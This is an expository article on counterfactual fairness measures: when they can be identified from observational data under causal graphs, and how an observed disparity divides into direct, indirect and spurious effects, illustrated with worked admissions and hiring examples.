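# When counterfactual fairness measures can be computed from observational data

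## What audit data show, and what a causal graph adds

A fairness audit examines decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place, for differences between groups. The groups differ in a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex or race that ought not to affect the decision. The auditor normally works from a table of past cases, in which each row gives one person's protected attribute, some other facts and the outcome. The observed gap is one group's rate of a given outcome minus the other's. Researchers also call it the total variation or the demographic parity gap.

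Many audit questions are counterfactual, meaning they concern what would have happened if something had been different. One example is whether a woman would have got a job if she had been a man. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, find the same kind of question in anti-discrimination law. American plaintiffs often have to show that a practice caused a disparity, and one test of unequal treatment is whether a similar person outside the protected group would have avoided the same outcome. A counterfactual fairness measure is a number that answers such a question. Auditors cannot compute it from the data alone, because the data do not record the same person as both a woman and a man. They therefore add causal assumptions, usually as a causal graph, and must then work out whether the data and graph together determine a single value for the measure.

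### One gap, two explanations

A much-used example comes from the University of California, Berkeley, whose admissions Peter Bickel and two colleagues analysed in 1975. Men had a better chance of admission than women, by 14 percentage points in the figures that Plečko and Bareinboim use. They turn the case into a small artificial model with three recorded variables: sex X (1 for men, 0 for women), department D (1 for sciences, 0 for arts and humanities) and admission Y (1 for admitted). Each applicant also has three unrecorded background factors, U_X, U_D and U_Y, which are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rest follows from three rules:

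X = 1 if U_X < 0.5

D = 1 if U_D < 0.5 + λX

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + αX + βD

λ is the effect of sex on the choice of department, β is the effect of department on the chance of admission, and α is any bonus the committee gives an applicant for being male. U_D stands for an applicant's personal leaning towards or away from science, and U_Y stands for the impression the applicant makes at interview.

A share 0.5 + λ of the men apply to the sciences, so men get in at the rate 0.1 + α + (0.5 + λ)β. Half the women apply to the sciences, so women get in at the rate 0.1 + 0.5β. The gap between the two rates is α + λβ.

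In the department model, α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7. The committee ignores sex, but more men than women choose the departments that admit more people, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In the bias model, α = 0.14, β = 0 and λ is still 0.2. The committee ignores the department and favours men directly, and the gap is again 0.14. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit in which the university works as in the department model but the plaintiffs' analysts propose the bias model. A court that knows only the 14-point gap has no basis for choosing between the two models.

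| Admission rate | Department model | Bias model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men, sciences | 80% | 24% |
| Women, sciences | 80% | 10% |
| Men, arts and humanities | 10% | 24% |
| Women, arts and humanities | 10% | 10% |
| All men | 59% | 24% |
| All women | 45% | 10% |
| Observed gap | 14 points | 14 points |

The example is limited because its two models, as the table shows, share the observed gap but differ almost everywhere else. A court with the admission rates for each department could therefore tell them apart. Part of the problem with the observed gap is just that it leaves out too much of the records. The rest of the problem remains even when the auditor keeps every column, and understanding it requires a precise definition of what it means to change someone's sex in a model.

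### Structural models and interventions

The three Berkeley rules and the distribution of the background factors together form a structural causal model. Such a model has four parts: a set of recorded variables V; a set of unrecorded background factors U; a probability distribution over U; and, for each recorded variable, a function that computes its value from some of the other variables and some of the background factors. The background factors represent the individual, and once their values are set, the functions determine all of that person's recorded variables.

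Suppose an applicant in the department model has U_X = 0.3, U_D = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.5. The applicant is a man because 0.3 is below 0.5. He applies to the sciences because 0.6 is below his threshold of 0.7, and he is admitted because 0.5 is below his resulting admission threshold of 0.8. The probability of a row is the total probability of all the combinations of background factors that lead to it. These row probabilities make up the observational distribution, which is the joint distribution of the recorded variables when nobody interferes, and an audit table is a sample from it.

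An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant and leaves the other functions and the background factors unchanged. Replacing the rule for X with X = 0 makes the applicant a woman. The threshold for the sciences drops to 0.5, so with U_D = 0.6 she applies to the arts and humanities, where the threshold for admission is 0.1, and she is rejected. The values of Y under the two interventions are this person's potential outcomes, written Y_x1 = 1 and Y_x0 = 0. Changing the applicant's sex changes the outcome even though the committee never looked at sex. If the department had been held fixed at the sciences, the applicant would have been admitted either way, so sex has an indirect effect here, through the choice of department, but no direct effect.

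Intervening on a variable differs from selecting people who already have a given value of it, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a hypothetical drug. Among patients who take it, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who do not. But if physicians gave it to everybody, 25 percent would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40 percent would. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and only they get the symptom that leads physicians to prescribe the drug. Most of the people who take it would therefore have done fairly well without it, and it is fatal to patients who lack the resistance.

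The same paper sorts causal questions into three layers, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest layer covers what can be learned from observation, such as survival among those who took the drug. The middle layer covers the results of interventions, such as survival if everyone took it. The top layer covers counterfactuals, which combine what happened with what would have happened otherwise. An example is how many of the patients who died untreated would have lived had they taken the drug. In the invented model the answer is about 2 percent, but no trial could measure this because patients who died untreated can't also be observed under treatment. The question about the woman who did not get the job is also in the top layer, while the hiring records provide only observational data.

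Two models can generate the same observational data but disagree about the effect of an intervention. Suppose we change the bias model so that the committee's rule depends on the background factor U_X instead of recorded sex. Applicants with U_X < 0.5 are admitted (Y = 1) if U_Y < 0.24, and everyone else is admitted if U_Y < 0.1. Because the applicants with U_X < 0.5 are exactly the men, this look-alike model generates the same data as the bias model for any number of applicants. An intervention that changes an applicant's sex from male to female lowers the chance of admission from 24 to 10 percent in the bias model, but has no effect in the look-alike model because U_X stays the same. The example is artificial for sex but realistic for race, where something unrecorded about a family's history may be correlated with race and influence the decision-maker directly.

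Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every structural causal model (all but a set of measure zero), complete knowledge of one layer leaves the layers above it underdetermined. For the step from observation to intervention, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that there are no exceptions. Without assumptions, no observational distribution determines all the results of interventions. Both results concern whole layers and an analyst who assumes nothing. A particular measure may still have a definite value under the right assumptions.

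### The assumptions lie in the missing arrows

Hardly any auditor can write down the functions of a real admissions office, but drawing a causal graph requires much less knowledge. The graph has one node for each recorded variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the function for the second takes the first as an input. A dashed double-headed arrow joins two variables when they share a background factor or their background factors are correlated, which means they may have a hidden common cause.

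The Berkeley graph has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex to admission. The department model and the bias model both fit this graph, although each has a coefficient of zero for one of the arrows. A model with a different form, in which only men who apply to the sciences get a bonus, also fits. All three fit because an arrow means only that one variable may directly influence another, with any strength and in any form.

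The analyst's assumptions lie in the arrows left out of the graph. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that a missing arrow is a claim of zero influence, and a missing dashed arrow is a claim of zero correlation between background factors. The Berkeley graph contains six such claims. Nobody will dispute three of them: admission affects neither the applicant's sex nor the department applied to, and the department does not affect sex. The other three, the missing dashed arrows, are harder to defend. Leaving out the one between sex and admission rules out the look-alike model. Leaving out the one between department and admission rules out any unrecorded trait that both draws people to the sciences and impresses the committee.

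That last omission matters for the most natural reading of the admission rates above. If a leaning towards science also helps at interview, the women who applied to the science departments are not comparable with the men who did. Fewer women than men chose the sciences, so those women have a stronger leaning on average, and an unbiased committee would admit them more often than the men. Equal admission rates within a department could therefore hide a bias against women.

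Pearl adds that no such assumption can be tested on its own from observational data, though a set of them sometimes can. If Z affects X, X affects Y and there are no other links, then Z and Y must be unrelated among people with the same X, and data can refute that. The Berkeley graph can't be tested this way because it has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence that the records could contradict. According to *Causal Humility* (2026), causal analysis can explain how a disparity arises, while statistical criteria only detect it, but causal conclusions depend more heavily on the validity of the model.

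### The standard fairness model

A dataset with ten columns has 45 pairs of variables, and a full graph requires a judgement about each pair. The standard fairness model removes the need for most of these judgements by sorting the columns into four groups. X is the protected attribute, which for simplicity has two values, x0 and x1. Z contains the confounders, which are recorded variables associated with X but not caused by it. W contains the mediators, which are recorded variables that X may affect and that may affect the outcome. Y is the outcome. Bareinboim and Plecko (2022), in their tutorial slides, credit the model to a 2018 paper by Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim.

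The graph has five solid arrows: X → W, X → Y, Z → W, Z → Y and W → Y. A dashed arrow between X and Z represents whatever historical process made them associated. The graph therefore assumes that neither X nor Z affects the other, that W affects neither of them, and that Y affects none of the other variables. The auditor doesn't have to specify how the variables within Z or within W affect each other, such as whether education affects occupation or the reverse.

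Only one of the six pairs of groups may have a hidden common cause. An imaginary audit of bank loans illustrates what it means to rule one out for the other five pairs. In this audit, X is race, Z is the postcode, W is education and income, and Y is the bank's decision.

| Pair | Unrecorded factor that would tie the two together | Does the model allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X and Z | Past segregation in housing | Yes |
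| X and W | Parents' wealth, which goes with race and pays for education | No |
| X and Y | A family's long history with the bank, which goes with race and reassures the loan officer | No |
| Z and W | Parents' wealth, which buys a house in a good area and pays for education | No |
| Z and Y | Savings that only the bank can see, which buy the house and secure the loan | No |
| W and Y | Reliability, which raises income and shows at interview | No |

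Parents' wealth appears twice, so one missing column can break several of the assumptions at once. How serious this is depends partly on who decides. If Y is the output of a program and the auditor has every input to it, hidden factors can affect Y only through the recorded columns, and three of the five exclusions hold by construction. A loan officer, however, sees much that is never recorded. Like the Berkeley graph, the standard fairness model links every pair of groups, so it is compatible with any joint distribution of X, Z, W and Y. Support for the model has to come from knowledge of how the decisions and the data arose.

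### Sorting real columns

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the template to COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The protected attribute is race, with white people as x0 and everyone else as x1. Age and sex go into Z, and Y is the prediction of high risk. The number of juvenile offences, the number of earlier offences and the degree of the charge go into W, and the template doesn't require anyone to specify how juvenile offences affect later ones. Non-white people were predicted to be high risk 9 percentage points more often. Under this grouping, the gap could have come from race itself, from the offence records, or from race's association with age and sex.

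The Adult dataset, an extract from the United States census that is widely used in fairness research, records sex, income and about a dozen other variables. In their slides, Bareinboim and Plecko sort census data of this kind with age and nationality in Z and education and employment in W. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, instead put education in Z, which assumes that sex does not affect education. With weekly working hours as the only mediator, they find that women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and that about 16 of those points are a direct effect of sex.

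Berarducci and colleagues then sort the data a second time, with household relationship and native country in Z and with working hours and occupation in W. Now 97 percent of the gap is spurious, meaning not caused by sex, and nearly all of that comes from household relationship. The total effect of sex shrinks to half a percentage point. (The gap itself is about 17 points this time, presumably because the records were prepared differently, since the sorting cannot change it.) They cautiously suggest that the disparity is mainly an artefact of household relationship. But the categories of that variable include husband and wife, and it is hard to see how sex could not influence which of the two a person is. An auditor who moved household relationship to W might well have to count most of the 97 percent as an effect of sex. The two analyses use the same template and dataset but reach opposite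 conclusions because they assign the variables to Z and W differently.

### What it takes for a measure to be identifiable

Suppose the auditor has settled on a graph. Whether the data then fix the value of a measure is a mathematical question, and Pearl gives the definition that the field uses. Let A be the assumptions, let P_M(V) be the observational distribution that a model M generates, and let Q(M) be the value of the measure in that model. Q is identifiable under A if, for any two models M1 and M2 that satisfy A,

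P_M1(V) = P_M2(V) implies Q(M1) = Q(M2).

A measure is identifiable if all models that satisfy the assumptions and match the data give it the same value. The auditor then doesn't need to know which model is true. Two such models that give different values are enough to show that the measure is not identifiable.

The Berkeley graph provides a case where the condition holds. Take the share of applicants who would get in if all of them were men, P(Y_x1 = 1), and write f_D and f_Y for the unknown functions behind department and admission. Then:

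P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = P(f_Y(1, f_D(1, U_D), U_Y) = 1 | X = 1)

= P(f_Y(1, f_D(1, U_D), U_Y) = 1)

= P(Y_x1 = 1)

The first line describes what happens to applicants who are men. The second drops the condition, which is valid because the graph has no dashed arrow at X, meaning that whatever determines sex is independent of U_D and U_Y. The third line is the definition of the potential outcome. So the admission rate among actual men equals the rate that would result if everyone were a man, and the auditor can read this rate from the table. Researchers call such a result non-parametric because the argument doesn't use the shape of f_D or f_Y.

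If the graph also has a dashed arrow between sex and admission, the second line no longer holds. The effect of sex on admission is then not identifiable, because the bias model and the look-alike model both satisfy the assumptions and generate identical data, but the effect is 14 points in the first and zero in the second.

Identifiability also depends on the measure. Plečko and Bareinboim consider a graph in which W and Y have a hidden common cause but X and Y have no confounders. The total effect of X on Y is still identifiable and equals the observed gap, but the indirect effect through W is not identifiable.

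These limits remain however large the sample is. Identification concerns what an auditor could compute from the exact observational distribution, as if the table had infinitely many rows. Estimation is the separate task of approximating that distribution from the rows at hand, and more data help with it. For example, the first of Berarducci and colleagues' two analyses uses sixteen levels of education, five bands of working hours and two sexes, which makes 160 cells. Some of these may hold very few people, and a larger census would fill them. But a million extra applicants would not help an auditor choose between the bias model and the look-alike model, because both produce the same distribution. Pearl contrasts this with Bayesian statistics, where the influence of an initial guess about a parameter tends to fade as observations accumulate. The influence of a causal assumption remains substantial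 at any sample size, and the assumption cannot be checked, even in principle, without an experiment.

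## The counterfactual measures and how they divide a disparity

An auditor who accepts the standard fairness model still has to choose which measures to compute. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divide the observed gap into the protected attribute's direct effect, its indirect effect through the mediators, and a spurious effect, which the attribute does not cause. Under the standard fairness model, the spurious effect comes from the attribute's association with the confounders.

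A spurious effect can still be unjust. In redlining, for example, lenders turn down people from certain areas. Where race and area are correlated, this produces a racial gap that is spurious in this technical sense.

### Three effects in one hiring case

Suppose a firm is hiring engineers. Women are x0 and men are x1, Z is age, W is the applicant's degree, and y means getting the job. The table starts with the women who applied, changes one thing in each row, and ends with the men who applied. The figures are made up.

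| Applicants | The firm treats them as | Degree | Share who get the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | Women | Their own | 30% |
| Women | Men | Their own | 36% |
| Women | Men | The one they would have taken as men | 45% |
| Men | Men | Their own | 50% |

The firm's records contain only the first and last rows. The second row is a nested counterfactual, written Y_{x1, W_x0}, because X is x1 for the decision but x0 for the degree. Someone who knew the structural model could compute it for each woman by running the function for W with X = x0, which gives her actual degree, and then running the function for Y with that degree and X = x1. In the third row, X is x1 in both functions, so her degree may change too. Her age never changes, because X does not affect Z.

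Each effect is the difference between two neighbouring rows.

Direct effect = P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0) − P(y | x0)

This is how much more likely a woman would be to get the job if she had been a man but kept the degree she has as a woman. Here, it is 36 − 30 = 6 points.

Indirect effect = P(y_x1 | x0) − P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0)

This measures how much further her chance would rise if she also had the degree she would have taken as a man. The rise is 45 − 36 = 9 points.

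Spurious effect = P(y | x1) − P(y_x1 | x0)

This measures how much more likely the actual men are to get the job than the women would be if they were men. Both terms set X to x1, so the remaining 5 points must come from other differences between the two groups, such as their ages.

### Why the parts add up

The proof adds and subtracts the two middle rows of the table:

P(y | x1) − P(y | x0)

= [P(y | x1) − P(y_x1 | x0)] + [P(y_x1 | x0) − P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0)] + [P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0) − P(y | x0)]

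= spurious effect + indirect effect + direct effect

With the signs used here, the three effects in the hiring case add up to the gap: 5 + 9 + 6 = 20 points. Zhang and Bareinboim call this result the causal explanation formula. Like Plečko and Bareinboim, they define the last two effects in the opposite direction, from x1 to x0, and therefore subtract them.

The proof makes no assumptions about the functions in the model or the distribution of the background factors. Because the sum is pure arithmetic, the three parts would add up to the gap even if the auditor had calculated them from a wrong graph, so a matching total does not show that the auditor's assumptions are correct.

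The sizes of the direct and indirect effects can also depend on which change comes first. Suppose, leaving age aside, that a degree raises a woman's chance of getting the job from 10 to 20 percent, but a man's from 10 to 40 percent. Of the women, 20 percent have the degree, and 60 percent would have had it if they had been men. The women's hiring rate is 12 percent, and it would have been 28 percent if they had been men.

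If the firm's treatment changes first, the rate rises from 12 to 16 percent and then to 28, so the direct effect is 4 points and the indirect effect is 12. If the degrees change first, the rate rises through the same values, but the indirect effect is 4 points and the direct effect is 12. Both orders are valid. They give different results because a degree raises the rate more for men than for women, and that extra increase comes from both routes together. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest averaging the two orders, which gives 8 points for each effect. The definitions above change the treatment first.

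### A firm that hires only on education

Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious effect with an invented lawsuit over religious discrimination. X is 1 for believers and 0 for non-believers, Z is 1 for applicants with higher education, and W is 1 for those who live far from a religious institution. In this society education makes people less religious, and believers tend to live near their places of worship. The firm ignores both religion and address. It hires everyone with higher education and nobody else. (The example has an arrow from education to religion where the standard fairness model has a dashed one. That makes no difference to the effects, because changing X leaves Z alone in either case.)

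The observed gap is −1, the largest possible in magnitude, because every non-believer gets a job and no believer does. If the non-believers had been believers with the same addresses, they would still have had their education and got the jobs, so the direct effect is zero. Moving them closer to a religious institution would not have changed the decision, so the indirect effect is also zero. The believers are all rejected, so the spurious effect is 0 − 1 = −1. These results support the firm's defence that the gap comes from education.

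An expert witness who had only the older causal measures would find no explanation for the gap. Zhang and Bareinboim compute six of them on 5,000 simulated applicants. Five come out within 0.02 of zero:

- the total effect of religion on everyone
- the total effect on non-believers alone
- the natural direct effect, which is the direct effect averaged over everyone
- the natural indirect effect, its counterpart for the mediators
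- the controlled direct effect, which changes X while holding Z and W at chosen values

These measures are correctly zero, because religion has no effect on hiring here. The sixth measure, quantitative input influence, compares the actual hiring rate with the rate after X is redrawn at random, independently of the other inputs. Zhang and Bareinboim report it as −0.33, which looks like a mistake, since they also prove that it must be zero when X has no direct effect and the records include every input to the decision.

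A gap of −1 also means that education and belief coincide perfectly in this society. A firm that hired on religion alone would have left the same records, so an auditor could not have recovered the effects from those data. The example only illustrates what the effects mean when the firm's rule is known. If instead 80 percent of non-believers and 30 percent of believers had higher education, the gap would be −50 points and again entirely spurious, but the records would include educated believers who got the job.

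### Gaps of zero

Effects with opposite signs can cancel, leaving no gap to prompt an investigation. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires accountants based on a test. Women (x1) score one point higher than men (x0) of the same age, and older candidates score higher than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession early, so the women who apply are younger than the men, by just enough to cancel their one-point advantage. Women and men therefore have the same distribution of scores, and about 72 percent of each get the job.

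If the men had been women of the same age, their scores would have been a point higher and about 87 percent would have got the job. The indirect effect is therefore +15 points and the spurious effect is −15. (Plečko and Bareinboim print −14 for the indirect effect and +14 for the spurious effect, but their equations give the values stated here.) Whether the cancellation is unfair depends on why women leave, which the model does not include. Plečko and Bareinboim think it may be acceptable if women leave willingly for other careers, but could reasonably be called unfair if bad conditions drive them out.

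Much larger effects can also cancel. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the observed gap is less than 1 point, while the direct effect is about −81 points and the indirect effect about +80.

### What a measure other than zero proves

Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure admissible for a mechanism if the measure is zero in every model that lacks the mechanism, so if an admissible measure is not zero, the mechanism exists.

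The direct effect is admissible for the direct mechanism. If the decision function f_Y does not use X, then f_Y(x1, Z, W_x0, U_Y) equals f_Y(x0, Z, W_x0, U_Y) for every applicant, so the direct effect is zero. Similarly, if X does not affect the mediators, then W_x1 equals W_x0, the second and third rows of the hiring table are the same, and the indirect effect is zero. The spurious effect is zero if nothing ties X to the other causes of the decision, because the women, had they been men, would then have done as well as the actual men.

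The observed gap is not evidence of any single mechanism. In the department model of Berkeley admissions, the gap is 14 points even though the committee ignores sex. The total effect of sex in that model is also 14 points, so it is not proof of direct discrimination either.

This guarantee applies only to the true value of an effect. An auditor who puts a column in the wrong group or overlooks a hidden common cause computes a different quantity, which may be nonzero even if nobody used the protected attribute.

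A measure can be zero even when the mechanism exists, so the converse of admissibility does not hold. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a start-up that bases hiring on sex, age and whether the applicant has a doctorate. It gives men a bonus of 20 percentage points among applicants under 40, and gives women the same bonus among older applicants. Half the applicants are under 40, so the direct effect averaged over everyone is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, even though the firm uses sex in every decision.

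### From everyone down to one person

The start-up's bias disappears because the direct effect is an average. For a group E, any direct or indirect effect has the form

Effect in E = Σ_u [Y_after(u) − Y_before(u)] × P(u | E)

where u stands for one person's background factors, "before" and "after" are the two settings that the effect compares, and P(u | E) is that kind of person's share of the group. A narrower group changes the weights but not the effect on any individual. Plečko and Bareinboim arrange the possible groups as a ladder.

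| Group | A question about the start-up |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | Does being a man help applicants on average? |
| People with the same X | Would it have helped the women who applied? |
| People with the same Z | Does it help applicants under 40? |
| People who also share mediators or the outcome | Would it have helped the women whom the firm rejected? |
| One person | Would it have helped this woman? |

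The start-up's direct effect averages zero across all applicants. It is +20 points for applicants under 40 and −20 points for older applicants. In Plečko and Bareinboim's model, women are younger on average than men, so the average effect is +3.6 points among women and −3.6 points among men.

If an effect is zero in each of several small groups, it is also zero in the large group they make up, but effects of +20 and −20 in the small groups can also average to zero. A finer measure can therefore detect a mechanism that a coarser one misses, and Plečko and Bareinboim call it more powerful. Grouping by age is finer than grouping by sex in this sense because, under the standard fairness model, the average effect within an age group is the same for its men and its women. The effect for all women is thus an average of the effects for the age groups, weighted by the number of women in each.

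The spurious effect does not extend below the level of X. It compares two groups with X set to the same value for both, and under the standard fairness model the difference between them disappears once they also have the same Z.

A finer measure can also support a partial defence. In a second version of the start-up example, men get a 10-point bonus only if their education score is below 20, and the direct effect averages about 9 points. The company replies that it mainly cares about highly educated applicants, and the effect is zero for those who score above 20. But more than nine-tenths of the applicants score below 20, and among them the company favours men.

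Measures restricted to people with the same outcome come closest to answering a complainant's question. For example, Pearl's probability of sufficiency is the share of rejected women who would have got the job had they been men. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a related quantity, the probability that a white applicant who got the job would still have got it had he been non-white.

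For one person, the effect on a yes-or-no decision can only be 1, 0 or −1. The standard fairness model and the records together determine the average effect for everyone, within groups defined by X and within groups defined by Z, but generally not for narrower groups.

### The link to discrimination law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats people worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice leaves one group worse off. Plečko and Bareinboim propose counting a direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment, and indirect and spurious effects as evidence of disparate impact, except when they pass through variables that an employer may use out of business necessity. If the engineering firm could justify its preference for certain degrees on those grounds, the indirect effect of 9 points would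 not count against it, but the direct effect of 6 points still would.

This translation is a proposal by researchers, not a legal rule, and it does not separate intentional from unintentional discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim say that unintended discrimination mostly falls under disparate impact, yet in one of their examples an executive's subconscious bias causes a direct effect on salaries. Conversely, a lender who chose postcodes to exclude a racial group, but never looked at race, would produce a spurious effect and no direct effect.

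## The case for group measures that graph and data determine

A firm's records contain only two of the four hiring rates that define the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Zhang and Bareinboim showed that, under the standard fairness model, an auditor can compute the other two from the same records. Bareinboim and Plečko later used this result to support their view of what a fairness audit should report.

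Plečko and Bareinboim give four conditions for a good set of measures. The measures should add up to the observed gap, each should be admissible for one mechanism, they should be as powerful as possible, and the graph and the records should determine their values. Power and identifiability conflict, because narrowing the group makes a measure more powerful but requires the auditor to assume more to get a single number. They therefore narrow the group only as far as the records and the standard fairness model allow.

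Two auditors who accept the same graph and hold the same records will get the same answer for these group measures, apart from sampling error. Neither has to guess the functions the firm uses to make decisions. The formulas contain only conditional probabilities, so auditors can estimate them with any statistical method, from regression to a deep neural network. However, these measures cannot show what would have happened to a particular applicant.

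### From counterfactuals to records

In the hiring case, x0 stands for women, x1 for men, Z for age and W for the applicant's degree. The standard fairness model gives the last two variables the form

W = f_W(X, Z, U_W)

Y = f_Y(X, Z, W, U_Y)

Take first the rate at which the women would get the job if they were men, P(y_x1 | x0). The graph has no arrow from X to Z, so a woman keeps her age when an intervention changes her sex. An auditor can therefore sort the women by age and add up over the ages, which is what the sign Σ_z means:

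P(y_x1 | x0) = Σ_z P(y_x1 | x0, z) P(z | x0)

For applicants of one age, Y_x1 equals f_Y(x1, z, f_W(x1, z, U_W), U_Y), which varies only with U_W and U_Y. The graph has no dashed arrow from X or Z to W or Y, so these two factors are independent of whatever determined the applicant's sex and age. Women of a given age would thus do as well, if they were men, as the men of that age would:

P(y_x1 | x0) = Σ_z P(y_x1 | x1, z) P(z | x0)

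This step requires the absence of dashed arrows at Z as well as at X. In the bank-loan audit, suppose that savings, which the data don't record, help people both to buy a house in a good area and to get a loan. Members of a group that segregation kept out of the area probably needed larger savings to move in. Race and savings would then be related among people with the same postcode, so comparing those people by race would mislead.

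For men, being treated as men is what actually happened, so their Y_x1 is the recorded outcome:

P(y_x1 | x0) = Σ_z P(y | x1, z) P(z | x0)

No counterfactual is left on the right-hand side. The auditor takes the men's hiring rate at each age and averages it over the women's ages. The men's actual rate is the same sum with the men's ages as weights, and the difference between the two is

Spurious effect = Σ_z P(y | x1, z) [P(z | x1) − P(z | x0)]

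The remaining rate is the nested counterfactual, in which the firm treats the women as men but each keeps the degree she has as a woman. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, call the first step unnesting. It sorts the women by the value of W_x0 and writes that value, w, in place of the inner counterfactual:

P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0) = Σ_{z,w} P(y_{x1, w}, W_x0 = w | x0, z) P(z | x0)

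Unnesting is valid in every structural model, because each woman has exactly one value of W_x0. For a woman that value is her actual degree, so the joint probability splits into two factors:

P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0) = Σ_{z,w} P(y_{x1, w} | x0, z, w) P(w | x0, z) P(z | x0)

With age and degree fixed, Y_{x1, w} equals f_Y(x1, z, w, U_Y) and varies only with U_Y. No dashed arrow joins Y to X, Z or W, so U_Y has the same distribution among these women as among men of the same age with the same degree. For those men the outcome under x1 and w is again the recorded one:

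P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0) = Σ_{z,w} P(y | x1, z, w) P(w | x0, z) P(z | x0)

The missing dashed arrow between W and Y is what supplies cross-world independence here, an assumption that no experiment can check directly.

The auditor can break down the women's actual rate by age and degree in the same way, and also the rate P(y_x1 | x0). Subtracting neighbouring rates gives the other two formulas:

Direct effect = Σ_{z,w} P(z | x0) P(w | x0, z) [P(y | x1, z, w) − P(y | x0, z, w)]

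Indirect effect = Σ_{z,w} P(z | x0) [P(w | x1, z) − P(w | x0, z)] P(y | x1, z, w)

Each of the three effects relies on a different set of the five missing dashed arrows. The direct effect relies on the three that would join Y to the other groups, the spurious effect on the four that would join X or Z to W or Y, and the indirect effect on all five.

### A worked example

Suppose another firm's records show the following rates. The figures are made up.

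| Applicants | Share of their sex | Share with a degree | Hiring rate without a degree | Hiring rate with a degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women under 40 | 60% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Women of 40 and over | 40% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Men under 40 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Men of 40 and over | 60% | 70% | 30% | 80% |

The hiring rates follow the rule P(y) = 0.2 + 0.1z + 0.3w + 0.2xw, where z is 1 for applicants aged 40 and over, w is 1 for those with a degree and x is 1 for men. A degree raises the hiring rate by 30 percentage points for women and 50 for men. The auditor doesn't know the rule and works only from the table.

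Among women under 40, the actual rate is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 percent. If the firm treated them as men and their degrees stayed the same, the rate would be 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35 percent. The same arithmetic gives the other rates.

| Hiring rate | Under 40 | 40 and over | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, actual | 29% | 45% | 35.4% |
| Women as men, with their own degrees | 35% | 55% | 43.0% |
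| Women as men, with the degrees they would have as men | 45% | 65% | 53.0% |
| Men, actual | 45% | 65% | 57.0% |

The observed gap is 57.0 − 35.4 = 21.6 points, of which 7.6 are direct, 10.0 are indirect and 4.0 are spurious. The bottom two rows of the table have the same values at each age, and their averages differ only because more of the men are 40 or over. Under the standard fairness model, this difference in averages is the entire spurious effect.

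As before, the split between direct and indirect effects depends on which change comes first. If the women first get the degrees they would have as men, while the firm still treats them as women, their rate rises from 35.4 to 41.4 percent. The indirect effect is then 6.0 points and the direct effect 11.6. Each effect differs by 4 points between the two orders because, at either age, the share of the women with a degree would be 20 points higher if they were men, and a degree raises a man's rate by 20 points more than a woman's (0.2 × 20 = 4).

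Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version of their formula based on the men instead. If the men had been women, 38.6 percent of them would have got the job, which is 3.2 points above the women's actual rate, and this difference is spurious. Restoring the men's own degrees adds 6.0 points, and treating them as men again adds another 12.4.

| How the auditor splits the gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
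| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, treatment first | 7.6 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Women, mediators first | 11.6 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Women, average of the two orders | 9.6 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Men's version | 12.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

The same records determine every figure, and every row adds up to 21.6, but the direct effect ranges from about a third of the gap to more than half. A plaintiff would prefer the last row, and the firm would prefer the first. Identification determines the value of a measure once someone has defined it, but not which definition to use, so an auditor ought to fix the order before seeing the results. Averaging the two orders treats both routes alike, but the resulting figure of 9.6 points doesn't correspond to any single change to the applicants.

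Checking the sum still helps catch errors. The table of formulas in Plečko and Bareinboim's appendix gives the spurious effect the opposite sign from their definition. An auditor who used that formula in the decomposition would get 7.6 + 10.0 − 4.0 = 13.6 points and would know that something was wrong.

The formulas also require both sexes in every relevant cell. To compute the direct effect, the auditor needs data on men at every combination of age and degree that occurs among the women. The firm in the religious discrimination example did not meet this condition because no believer had a higher education. Berarducci and colleagues may have come close to violating it when they put household relationship into Z. If the census lists no man as a wife, the rate of low income among male wives is undefined, and so is the spurious effect that depends on it. A fitted regression will still produce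 a number for the empty cell, but that number comes from the shape of the regression curve.

### How far down the ladder the formulas reach

Plečko and Bareinboim prove which effects are identifiable from the records for any causal graph that fits the standard fairness model. The total, direct and indirect effects are identifiable when averaged over everyone, over people with the same X or over people with the same Z. They are not identifiable for groups that share mediators or an outcome, or for a single person, unless the graph lacks the relevant path and the effect is therefore zero. The spurious effect exists only when averaging over everyone or over people with the same X, and it is identifiable in both cases.

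The formulas for the identifiable rungs differ only in how they weight the ages. The average over everyone uses P(z), the average for women uses P(z | x0), and the effect at one age needs no weights. If half the applicants are men, the direct effect for the second firm is as follows.

| Group | Direct effect |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | 8.0 points |
| Women | 7.6 points |
| Men | 8.4 points |
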